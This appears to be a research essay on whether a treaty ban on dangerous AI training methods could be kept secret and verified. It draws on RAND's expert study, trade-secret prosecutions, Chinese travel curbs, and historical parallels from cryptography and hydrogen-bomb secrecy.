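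Small insights can be as valuable as large ones. The RAND team saw no strong link between how much an insight matters and how easy it is to protect. The transformer's core mechanism is compact, and participants in the team's workshop thought an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Some methods are also easier to infer from the finished product than others. Anyone could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering, but a subtle change to training may leave no visible sign. In that case, a covert project has to reinvent the method or find somebody who knows it.

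A thief who takes a model can run it immediately, but has only that model. A method can improve every model its new owner trains, if the owner has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state with half a million hidden chips could use most of what a defector told it. A private group with 16 chips could not, although it might sell the idea to someone who could. Methods for improving a finished model are an exception, because a small team can often afford to apply them to a model it has downloaded.

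### What RAND's experts thought

RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI research, AI safety, hardware and security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. For each way of obtaining an insight without permission, the experts judged, yes or no, whether adversaries at five levels of strength could manage it and whether a defender could do much about it. The researchers turned the answers into scores on a five-point scale and adjusted the recommended protections where attackers scored far above defenders. They interviewed participants afterwards and asked for comments on a draft.

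The resulting list has 44 such routes, which security specialists call attack vectors, in nine categories. Most also appear in RAND's earlier study of how to protect trained models. Six are new, mainly because a method can leak through conversation or a glimpse of a screen, while a trained model is a file too large to steal that way.

The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for all five classes of adversary. Even the weakest, a single person with a few days and $1,000, could benefit from a former employee who talks or a company that sets up its systems carelessly, because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about employees letting something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk.

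These are the opinions of 20 people about what is possible, and they do not show how often it happens. The AI Futures Project's rough guesses are still among the few attempts to quantify leakage. But the RAND participants overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of people, even though they disagreed about much else.

### The price of keeping a method secret

RAND describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop one class of adversary.

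| Level | Adversary | Adversary's resources | What the level asks of the people who know the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Discuss sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Accept monitoring, formal compartments and a ban on personal devices for AI research |
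| 4 | Most state operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Follow strict travel rules, report relationships and let the company review publications |
| 5 | The top priorities of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Pass government-style vetting, give up remote work and perhaps live on site |

The security measures become much more burdensome at levels 4 and 5. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. Constructing the buildings alone can take years, and a company may need government help to vet staff and check suppliers. Even then, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest operations.

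Some participants with a background in conventional computer security doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing justified the expense, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. Both sides mostly accepted that strong security is expensive.

AI tools make secrecy harder to maintain. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show a researcher material from a compartment the researcher isn't supposed to see. RAND's security level 4 would rule out assistants that run on outside servers, which is a large sacrifice if agents are doing much of the engineering.

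The adversary a ban has to guard against is usually a state, which means level 4 or 5. A company operating legally that discovered a forbidden method by accident would have to guard it about as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its designs. Most companies have far weaker security, and Plan A, which relies on publishing nearly all research, would not try to raise it to that level.

A ban makes leaks easier to limit. A company that profits from a method has to share it with the engineers who apply it, and each of them could leak it. A forbidden method has no legal users, so its owner can delete the code and the number of people who know it stops growing. But somebody may still have to keep a copy. *Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty would have governments set up secure channels for researchers who discover something forbidden by accident, and pass their reports to an international research-control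 division. Over the years, that division would collect dangerous methods that every covert project would want to see.

### Trade-secret cases

Court cases give some idea of how methods leave companies. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors alleged in their indictment that he copied more than 1,000 files. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models.

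Ding was meanwhile talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting the company. Ding was still working at Google more than seven months after the last upload.

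A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires a link to a foreign state. The judge, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

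On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

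Ding's theft left a trail because it was large. Someone who memorized a training method and left Google would have uploaded nothing, and prosecutors would have had much less to show a jury. The case is therefore poor evidence about how often compact ideas leak, but it shows that a determined insider can go unnoticed for a long time at a company with good security.

A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI shows how hard it is to prove that knowledge moved with a person. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets, including source code for the Grok chatbot, through former xAI employees. A federal judge permanently dismissed the case in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that Li revealed any in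 a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Asan (2026), in *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*, adds that the judge criticized xAI for treating questions about a candidate's past work as requests for secrets. Companies routinely ask such questions, and the answers can reveal which approaches worked.

Many employees move between technology companies. OpenAI says 400 have joined it from Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 in a dispute over consumer devices, not AI methods. OpenAI sued back in November, claiming that an employee who spent six months at OpenAI had returned to Apple with OpenAI's plans. Both cases are still open. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies increasingly file such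 suits because they have few other ways to protect their technology.

A ban that made sharing the method a crime would make some prosecutions easier, because prosecutors would not have to prove whom the sharing benefited. The espionage charges against Ding failed on that point. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant shared the method.

### Limits on researchers' travel

China is already trying to keep AI knowledge in the country by restricting travel by the people who have it. In 2025 its authorities advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the government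 chooses people for their importance to the country and not only for their rank. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state companies in similar ways, but Fortune (2026) notes that the focus on AI and the reach into private business are new.

The Chinese government has since put some of this into formal rules. Regulations on foreign investment that took effect on July 1 restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Travel rules of September 15 let officials stop people they consider a danger to industrial or technological security from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also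 needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

These measures would both help and hinder an algorithm ban. They show that a government can list the people who matter and keep track of them, which is most of what MIRI's treaty would require. But they also keep those people where a foreign inspector cannot easily speak to them in private, and where a state project could recruit them without anyone abroad noticing that they had disappeared. Engineers who need permission to leave the country also have little chance to become whistleblowers abroad.

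Travel limits may also drive people away. Bloomberg's report warns that engineers with global ambitions may leave China earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be on a list. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing talent home but "it now seems these might be one way journeys". A country that announced a ban in advance would similarly risk losing researchers who wanted to continue the forbidden work.

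### Counting the experts

MIRI argues that a research ban can be verified because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people worldwide have the skills to break it. Two large governments could monitor that many people. *Article IX* would let an international body interview people who used to do forbidden research and track where they work and live.

The number of people inspectors would need to watch depends on which skill one counts. A note to *Article IX* cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to build a leading model. If a covert project needed several of them, inspectors could feasibly watch them all. But Luan was describing whom a company would trust with its money. A government with no competitors to beat could settle for less experienced people and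 accept some failed training runs.

A large project is also harder to hide because every member might expose it. If each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that a project of n people stays secret for t years is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 0.5%, a project of 100 people has a 0.7% chance of staying secret for ten years, and a project of 10 people has a 61% chance. A state that kept its staff on a closed site might get p down to 0.1%, which would raise those chances to 37% and 90%. Nobody knows the real value of p, but the formula supports MIRI's argument if a covert project needs at least 100 people. DeepSeek had more than 100 people, though it was small compared with its rivals.

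The more serious weakness is that the pool of experts is not fixed. According to Bloomberg's report, much of China's top AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. So a large share of one of the world's two strongest groups of researchers became prominent in about three and a half years. Over the decades that MIRI's halt could last, a state could secretly train mathematicians and physicists who had never worked in AI and so would not be on anybody's list. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were likewise newcomers, with no experience of weapons design.

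New recruits would have a harder time than the physicists did, because AI researchers learn so much by running experiments. The recruits would also need teachers, who would probably be on the list. I expect the list to work best in the first few years of a ban, when nearly everyone with the skills has recently worked for a known company, and to become less useful as it ages.

### What AI research agents change

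Agents weaken MIRI's argument by reducing the number of people a project needs. If ten people with agents could do the work of a hundred, then by the formula above, with p at 0.5%, the project's chance of staying hidden for ten years would rise from under 1% to 61%. A project's managers would not have to plan for agents going to conferences or contacting a foreign embassy out of conscience.

The gain today is probably smaller than tenfold. OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team they would trade for their agents, and their answers imply that a group of 100 would shrink only to 60. At p = 0.5%, a project with 60 people has a 5% chance of staying secret for ten years. The researchers also work at a company with the best agents and plenty of chips.

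If AI agents remain better at engineering than at judging ideas, as Kirgis and colleagues found, a covert project can do without most of its engineers but still needs a few people with good research judgment. Those people are the small group Luan described, and they are the easiest to track. For now, agents therefore make the long list of tens of thousands less useful and the short list more useful.

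This would stop being true once agents also had good judgment. The number of experts would no longer be much help in judging who could break a ban, and inspectors would have to rely on finding the chips that the agents run on. MIRI's other limits, on chips and training runs, would have to make up for the weaker research ban.

### What happens to the researchers

A ban would leave some skilled people without the work they were good at. Under Plan A, most researchers could move to another project in the same building, while MIRI's treaty would displace far more.

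*Article IX* treats these people mainly as a risk. Governments would explain to researchers in neighboring fields what was forbidden, punish violations severely enough to deter them, and help inspectors keep track of former researchers. A note suggests that signatories could consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to anyone who deliberately tried to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. The article has no plan for paying or retraining anyone.

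Its notes do mention a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which paid weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union to do civilian research. The reasoning was that a scientist with a salary at home is less likely to sell what he knows to another government. The center grew out of the Nunn-Lugar program of 1991, under which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

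The same reasoning applies to AI, but the price would be higher. Soviet weapons scientists had lost much of their income when their state collapsed, so modest grants could make a difference. Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and Walsh mentions American offers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. For example, paying 10,000 displaced researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $5 billion a year. Two governments that believe they are preventing a catastrophe could afford that, though it might be difficult to defend to voters.

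Money would also sway some AI researchers less than others. Many are already rich enough not to need a grant, and those most tempted by a covert project may want to see whether the forbidden method works. A physicist could satisfy some of that curiosity with civilian research, and an AI researcher might do so with safety research or medical applications, which MIRI's draft would still allow.

Tracking people without offering them anything can alienate them. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that prosecuted a number of academics of Chinese origin. Most of those prosecutions failed, according to The Wire China, and the Biden administration ended the program in 2022 after criticism from rights groups. Inspectors who want former researchers to report suspicious job offers need their goodwill, and are unlikely to get it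 by treating them as suspects.

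## Cryptography: secret algorithms that outsiders rediscovered

Governments have tried to control algorithms before, mostly in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Someone can leave a building with a cryptographic method in their head, as they can with an AI training method. In at least two cases, outsiders independently discovered a method that a government agency had kept secret, and the approximate dates of both discoveries are known.

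### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key, the only one that can decrypt it.

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, himself included, thought it was obviously impossible to send secure messages without first sharing a secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that a recipient could have an advantage over an eavesdropper without sharing a secret with the sender. One night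 Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could do the same, and he proved within minutes that it could. He wrote up the proof for GCHQ in January 1970.

Nearly four years later, in November 1973, his colleague Clifford Cocks proposed a usable method. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes the product N. The sender raises the message to the power N and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. Only someone who knows P and Q can recover the message, and finding them from N is extremely slow. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, then devised a way for two people to agree on a key in public. They share two numbers, x and q, and each picks a secret number, a or b. Keeping only remainders after dividing by q, one sends x^a and the other sends x^b, and both can then compute x^(ab). Ellis calls this the sort of idea that is obvious once someone else has thought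 of it.

Outsiders soon rediscovered these methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, presented the general idea in June 1976 and that November published the same key exchange Williamson had found. Ralph Merkle had worked out a cruder scheme as a student at Berkeley in 1974, but it was not published until 1978. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, described the RSA algorithm in April 1977. Ellis considers Cocks's method a special case of it.

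GCHQ published Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. But Ellis says that nobody at GCHQ anticipated Merkle and Hellman's other family of public-key methods, which were based on the problem of packing a knapsack and turned out to be weak.

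### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies the differences between the encrypted versions. Some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key.

Researchers at IBM knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, seems to have known of it already. IBM chose the cipher's substitution tables to resist the attack and, after talks with the NSA, kept its reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), working at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published the attack in 1990. It broke several other ciphers,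 but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that the team had known about the attack when it designed DES.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976, or 1974 counting Merkle | 4 to 6 years |
| Encryption based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3 years |
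| Public key exchange | Between 1974 and August 1976 | 1976 | Under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

Demand probably explains part of the difference. By the mid-1970s, computer networks had given people outside government a practical reason to want secure messages between strangers, and several were working on the problem. But few outsiders were attacking modern ciphers in 1974, because hardly any were public. Universities had almost no cryptographers until DES and the public-key papers created the field.

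DES itself probably also helped to hide the attack. It was the cipher outsiders studied most, and IBM had designed it to resist this attack. A researcher who tried the idea on DES in 1980 might have given up, although it worked very well on weaker ciphers that appeared later. The unexplained design of the substitution tables was a hint of a sort, and outsiders noticed it, but many suspected a hidden weakness rather than a hidden strength.

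Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that a secret lasts longer when few people are looking for it, which agrees with Merton's condition for multiple discovery. An AI method that cuts training costs is in much more demand than an attack on ciphers was in 1974. That demand would remain under a ban, though fewer people could act on it.

### American attempts at control

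GCHQ and the NSA kept their own findings secret, but an algorithm ban would also have to restrain other people's research. The United States began trying to do that in the late 1970s.

The first attempts to keep cryptography secret used existing laws. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that cryptography talks at a conference might break weapons export rules. The talks went ahead. In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and one from a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Such an order makes it a crime for inventors to disclose their own work. After protests, the government lifted both within months.

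In 1981 a study group that included the NSA and academic societies recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Most papers passed without trouble. The best-known test came in 1989, after Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish the paper describing them, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. The agreement failed because one of the paper's reviewers passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

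The longest-lasting control was on exports. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad. Many companies instead sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using about 120 ordinary workstations and two larger machines. Meanwhile Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP, released in 1991, had spread abroad with full-strength encryption. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also printed the program's source code in a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

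The government moved most commercial encryption from the weapons list to less strict trade rules at the end of 1996 and removed most of the remaining restrictions in January 2000. By then the controls were mainly hurting American software companies, whose foreign competitors could sell stronger products.

These controls failed partly because they covered only one country. No American secrecy order or review system could have stopped Biham and Shamir from publishing in Israel. A treaty like MIRI's would cover more countries and would ban the research as well as its export. The cryptography record is therefore better evidence about a domestic ban, or about states that refuse to sign, than about a treaty that the leading countries enforce.

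### What the courts decided

Two lawsuits often appear in popular accounts as the rulings that ended the export controls. Neither produced a final judgment that did so.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he would need a license as an arms exporter. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1 but stressed that its holding was narrow. That September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first and the rehearing never took place. The 1999 opinion, though often quoted by commentators, is therefore not binding precedent.

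Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a license, but not the same code in electronic form. A district court ruled for the government. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough interest, such as national security. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to the lower court to consider Junger's challenge to a new, looser version of them.

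The courts did not settle how far the government may restrict publication of a dangerous algorithm, and the same question applies to bans on AI research.

### A secret that Google announced

A recent case shows how quickly outsiders can find a method once they know it exists. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could break elliptic-curve cryptography, a kind of public-key system that protects most web traffic and Bitcoin. Google announced on March 31, 2026 (the date given in PQShield's *Improved Quantum Attacks on Elliptic Curves*) that such an attack would need fewer resources than people had thought. It withheld the circuit, or sequence of quantum operations, that justified this estimate, but it published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the circuit exists without revealing it, and a program that could check and score other people's circuits.

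Two months later, on June 1, a French researcher submitted an open paper with circuits for the same step, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). A public contest using Google's checker had opened two days earlier. According to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), more than 100 people took part. In about two months, they cut the contest's resource score (working memory multiplied by the number of computationally demanding operations) by 86%, to less than half of Google's figure. The contestants caution in their paper that Google counted resources differently, so the lower score does not prove that their circuit is better.

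Google withheld the circuit but gave outsiders nearly every other kind of hint. They knew that the method existed and how good it was, and they could score each attempt immediately. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, later wrote that the main technique was already visible in an earlier paper by the team. AI training methods are harder to score, but Google's experience still suggests that it is risky for a regulator to confirm that a method works, even if the details stay secret.

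### Two companies, one kind of secret

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

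Anthropic had been more open when the practical risk was small. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude models. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked only on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

Two companies finding such weaknesses within months of each other suggests that the secret won't last long, but it is hard to estimate how long. Suppose the second company needed three months more than the first. If discoveries come at random at a steady rate, one three-month wait is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from one month to about five years (a 90% interval). The chance that a third equally capable laboratory would find the weakness within a year is nearly 100% if the average is one month and about 19% if it is five years. It is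 also unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they didn't, the timing is weaker evidence of how long either weakness would stay secret.

The searches were probably not independent either, since both companies test their models on cryptography and train them on much of the same literature. In October they had also separately published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem cannot be solved much faster than by trying a large share of the possible answers. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses both preprints. A laboratory with different methods or weaker models might take longer. A rough guess, based on the lags between public models, is that a Chinese company could within about a year have models as strong as those the two companies tested.

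Open research is also moving in this direction. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, academics at Bochum built on the October results within weeks. They posted a new algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, with a running time of

2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4)))

where b is the key size in bits. Earlier general methods took about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2^128 for a 256-bit key. The new formula grows more slowly for very large b, but the O hides a constant, so nobody can tell from it whether the method helps at the sizes people use. The academics gave no cost for a real key. There is no public evidence that the companies' secret uses the same idea.

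### How the warning became a hint

The government could not protect users without telling them to change something. On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to the new standards because of unspecified discoveries, and cryptographers searched its advisory for clues. By December 4 several had pointed to P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard that the NSA stopped recommending in 2015, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google and Mozilla were already moving their browsers away from it. Mozilla did not know what the discoveries were, but understood that they included a substantial advance in attacks using ordinary computers. Cook (2026) noted on December 5, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, that the rumors had been narrowing for a couple of weeks.

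If the cryptographers guessed correctly, anyone looking for the attack now knows which system to study and that ordinary computers are enough. The NSA accepted that risk because the warning lets defenders replace the system. A regulator banning a dangerous AI method would also have to choose how much to reveal, but would have no equivalent of the new standards for everyone to switch to.

A small disclosure can reveal more than its author expects. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi reports that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, posted a coded fingerprint of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper on November 29. By 7:10 the next morning, somebody had worked out the title, which described the main result. Anthropic published the paper, on a different branch of cryptography, that evening.

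According to the Financial Times, as summarized in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research or confine it to small teams that coordinate with the agency. This resembles the voluntary system of 1981, though two companies are much easier to supervise than a whole academic field. On December 6, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the companies appeared to be continuing the research. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

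The companies are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The controls of the 1970s included nothing like this. If people increasingly need a strong AI model to find a dangerous method, the model's owner can refuse to help them. That would hinder a private group, but not a state with its own strong models. Once open-weight models become good enough, it would not hinder anyone.

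### Where the parallel is weak

The classic cryptographic discoveries needed almost no equipment. Ellis worked out his proof in bed, and Merkle was an undergraduate. A covert project would probably take longer to reinvent most AI methods than open researchers took to match GCHQ, because those methods need experiments and its members couldn't talk or publish freely. The comparison fits best for compact methods that a researcher can test on small models.

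The record of past secrets is also incomplete. Ellis says that agencies normally release a secret only once continued secrecy clearly has no further benefit. A method usually meets that condition only after outsiders have published it. Historians therefore see mostly the methods that outsiders rediscovered, so the average gap in the table is probably too short.

The December warning may involve a current example. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 because it already knew of a weakness. If so, the secret lasted at least eleven years. But the NSA may have wanted a larger safety margin. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency also called the discovery new.

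Unreported rediscoveries could also make secrecy look stronger than it was. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for sixteen years, counting from IBM's discovery to Biham and Shamir's publication. If the NSA did know the attack first, IBM had rediscovered it by 1974, and the public did not learn this for twenty years. Other governments' codebreakers may also have found it and kept quiet. A covert AI project would keep quiet too, so the date of a public rediscovery is only the latest date by which a secret project could have had the method.

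## Weapons research under secrecy and treaty bans

Building a weapon takes equipment, experiments and a large staff, unlike making the cryptographic discoveries of the 1970s. Weapons programs are therefore a closer match for a covert AI project, and governments have worked hard to keep them secret.

### Five hydrogen bombs

Five countries tested hydrogen bombs between 1952 and 1968, while the United States kept the central idea, the Teller–Ulam design, secret. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives the dates of each country's first tests. Billaud directed the French laboratory that designed the weapons.

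| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen-bomb test | Interval | Outside information it may have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | None |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953, or November 1955 for a bomb of the modern type | 4 years, or 6 years 3 months | Spies' reports of an American plan that didn't work; perhaps debris from an American test |
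| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | Debris from a Soviet test |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | None established |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | A tip from a foreign source |

The Soviet case is the most disputed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Moscow detailed accounts of American hydrogen-bomb research up to 1946. But the plan he described did not work. For *The H-Bomb* (1990), Hirsch and Mathews obtained a 1952 memorandum in which Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, wrote that every important point of the 1946 program had been wrong. Bethe thought the Americans had reached the successful design through a series of accidents. He wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

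Three years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same idea. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the American test revealed the idea, because a skilled team could have inferred it from the fallout that spread through the atmosphere. Bethe agreed that this would have taken about three years, but said he couldn't prove it.

Later evidence favors independent invention of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), declassified Soviet documents show that information from spies was of limited value. Even after Soviet scientists had built their own version, they weren't sure whether the American bombs worked the same way, which would be odd if they had copied the idea from American fallout. They seem to have reached the idea through their own 1953 design, which American experts had dismissed as a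 dead end. The Soviet security services also never claimed credit, although doing so would have embarrassed Andrei Sakharov, the bomb's best-known designer, after he became a dissident. According to the Harvard Gazette (2009), the historians David Holloway and Mark Kramer were skeptical of a book's claim that an agent at Los Alamos had supplied the secret, though Holloway still considered the origin of the Soviet idea an open question.

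If Wellerstein and Geist are right, Bethe greatly underestimated how likely a second team was to find the idea. He knew how much luck the first discovery had taken, but the Soviet team didn't need the same luck. Regulators who ask the inventors of an AI method how hard it would be to reinvent may get a similarly biased answer.

Britain probably had a hint. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had learned the key idea from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had given them the debris to get a second opinion on what the test showed.

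France had hints too, but they didn't help much at first. By 1965 its scientists knew that hydrogen bombs worked and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were. They also had better computers than the Americans had in the late 1940s. Billaud recalls that the information was too obscure for his team to know what to do with it. The defense ministry repeatedly refused to pay for the work, and the French government hardly supported it until 1966. France tested its bomb two years later, with help from the foreign tip.

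China tested a hydrogen bomb a year before France, although its first atomic test had come more than four years after France's. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, counts a December 1966 test as China's first of a hydrogen bomb, which puts it only two years and two months after the country's first atomic test. Bethe called China's speed a puzzle. The French and Chinese dates fit the effort each government made at least as well as they fit its access to secrets. However, all five countries had already built atomic bombs, so the comparison is little evidence of how a weaker program would have done.

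### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, a rule lawyers call "born secret". A physicist who had never worked for the government or seen a classified document could break the law by publishing their own idea. The rule is probably the closest American precedent for a law against sharing an AI method, because it applies even to people who make a discovery independently.

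The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had tried to work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents and from conversations with scientists and people at weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The Energy Department sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. In September a newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court had ruled, so the case didn't settle whether the rule is constitutional.

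The lawsuit made the secret easier to find, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) explains in *Knowing Machines*. It drew attention to the article, in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, and encouraged others to look. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 report on weapons development, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book had covered the subject. The cryptographers who studied the NSA's warning in December 2026 likewise used an official action as a clue.

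The idea had stayed out of the press for 27 years, but by 1979 every government that wanted it badly enough had found it. Morland's readers could not build a bomb from his explanation because they had no nuclear material or laboratory. A published AI training method would be more useful to its readers, since some of them would already have the chips to try it.

### Can a weapon be uninvented?

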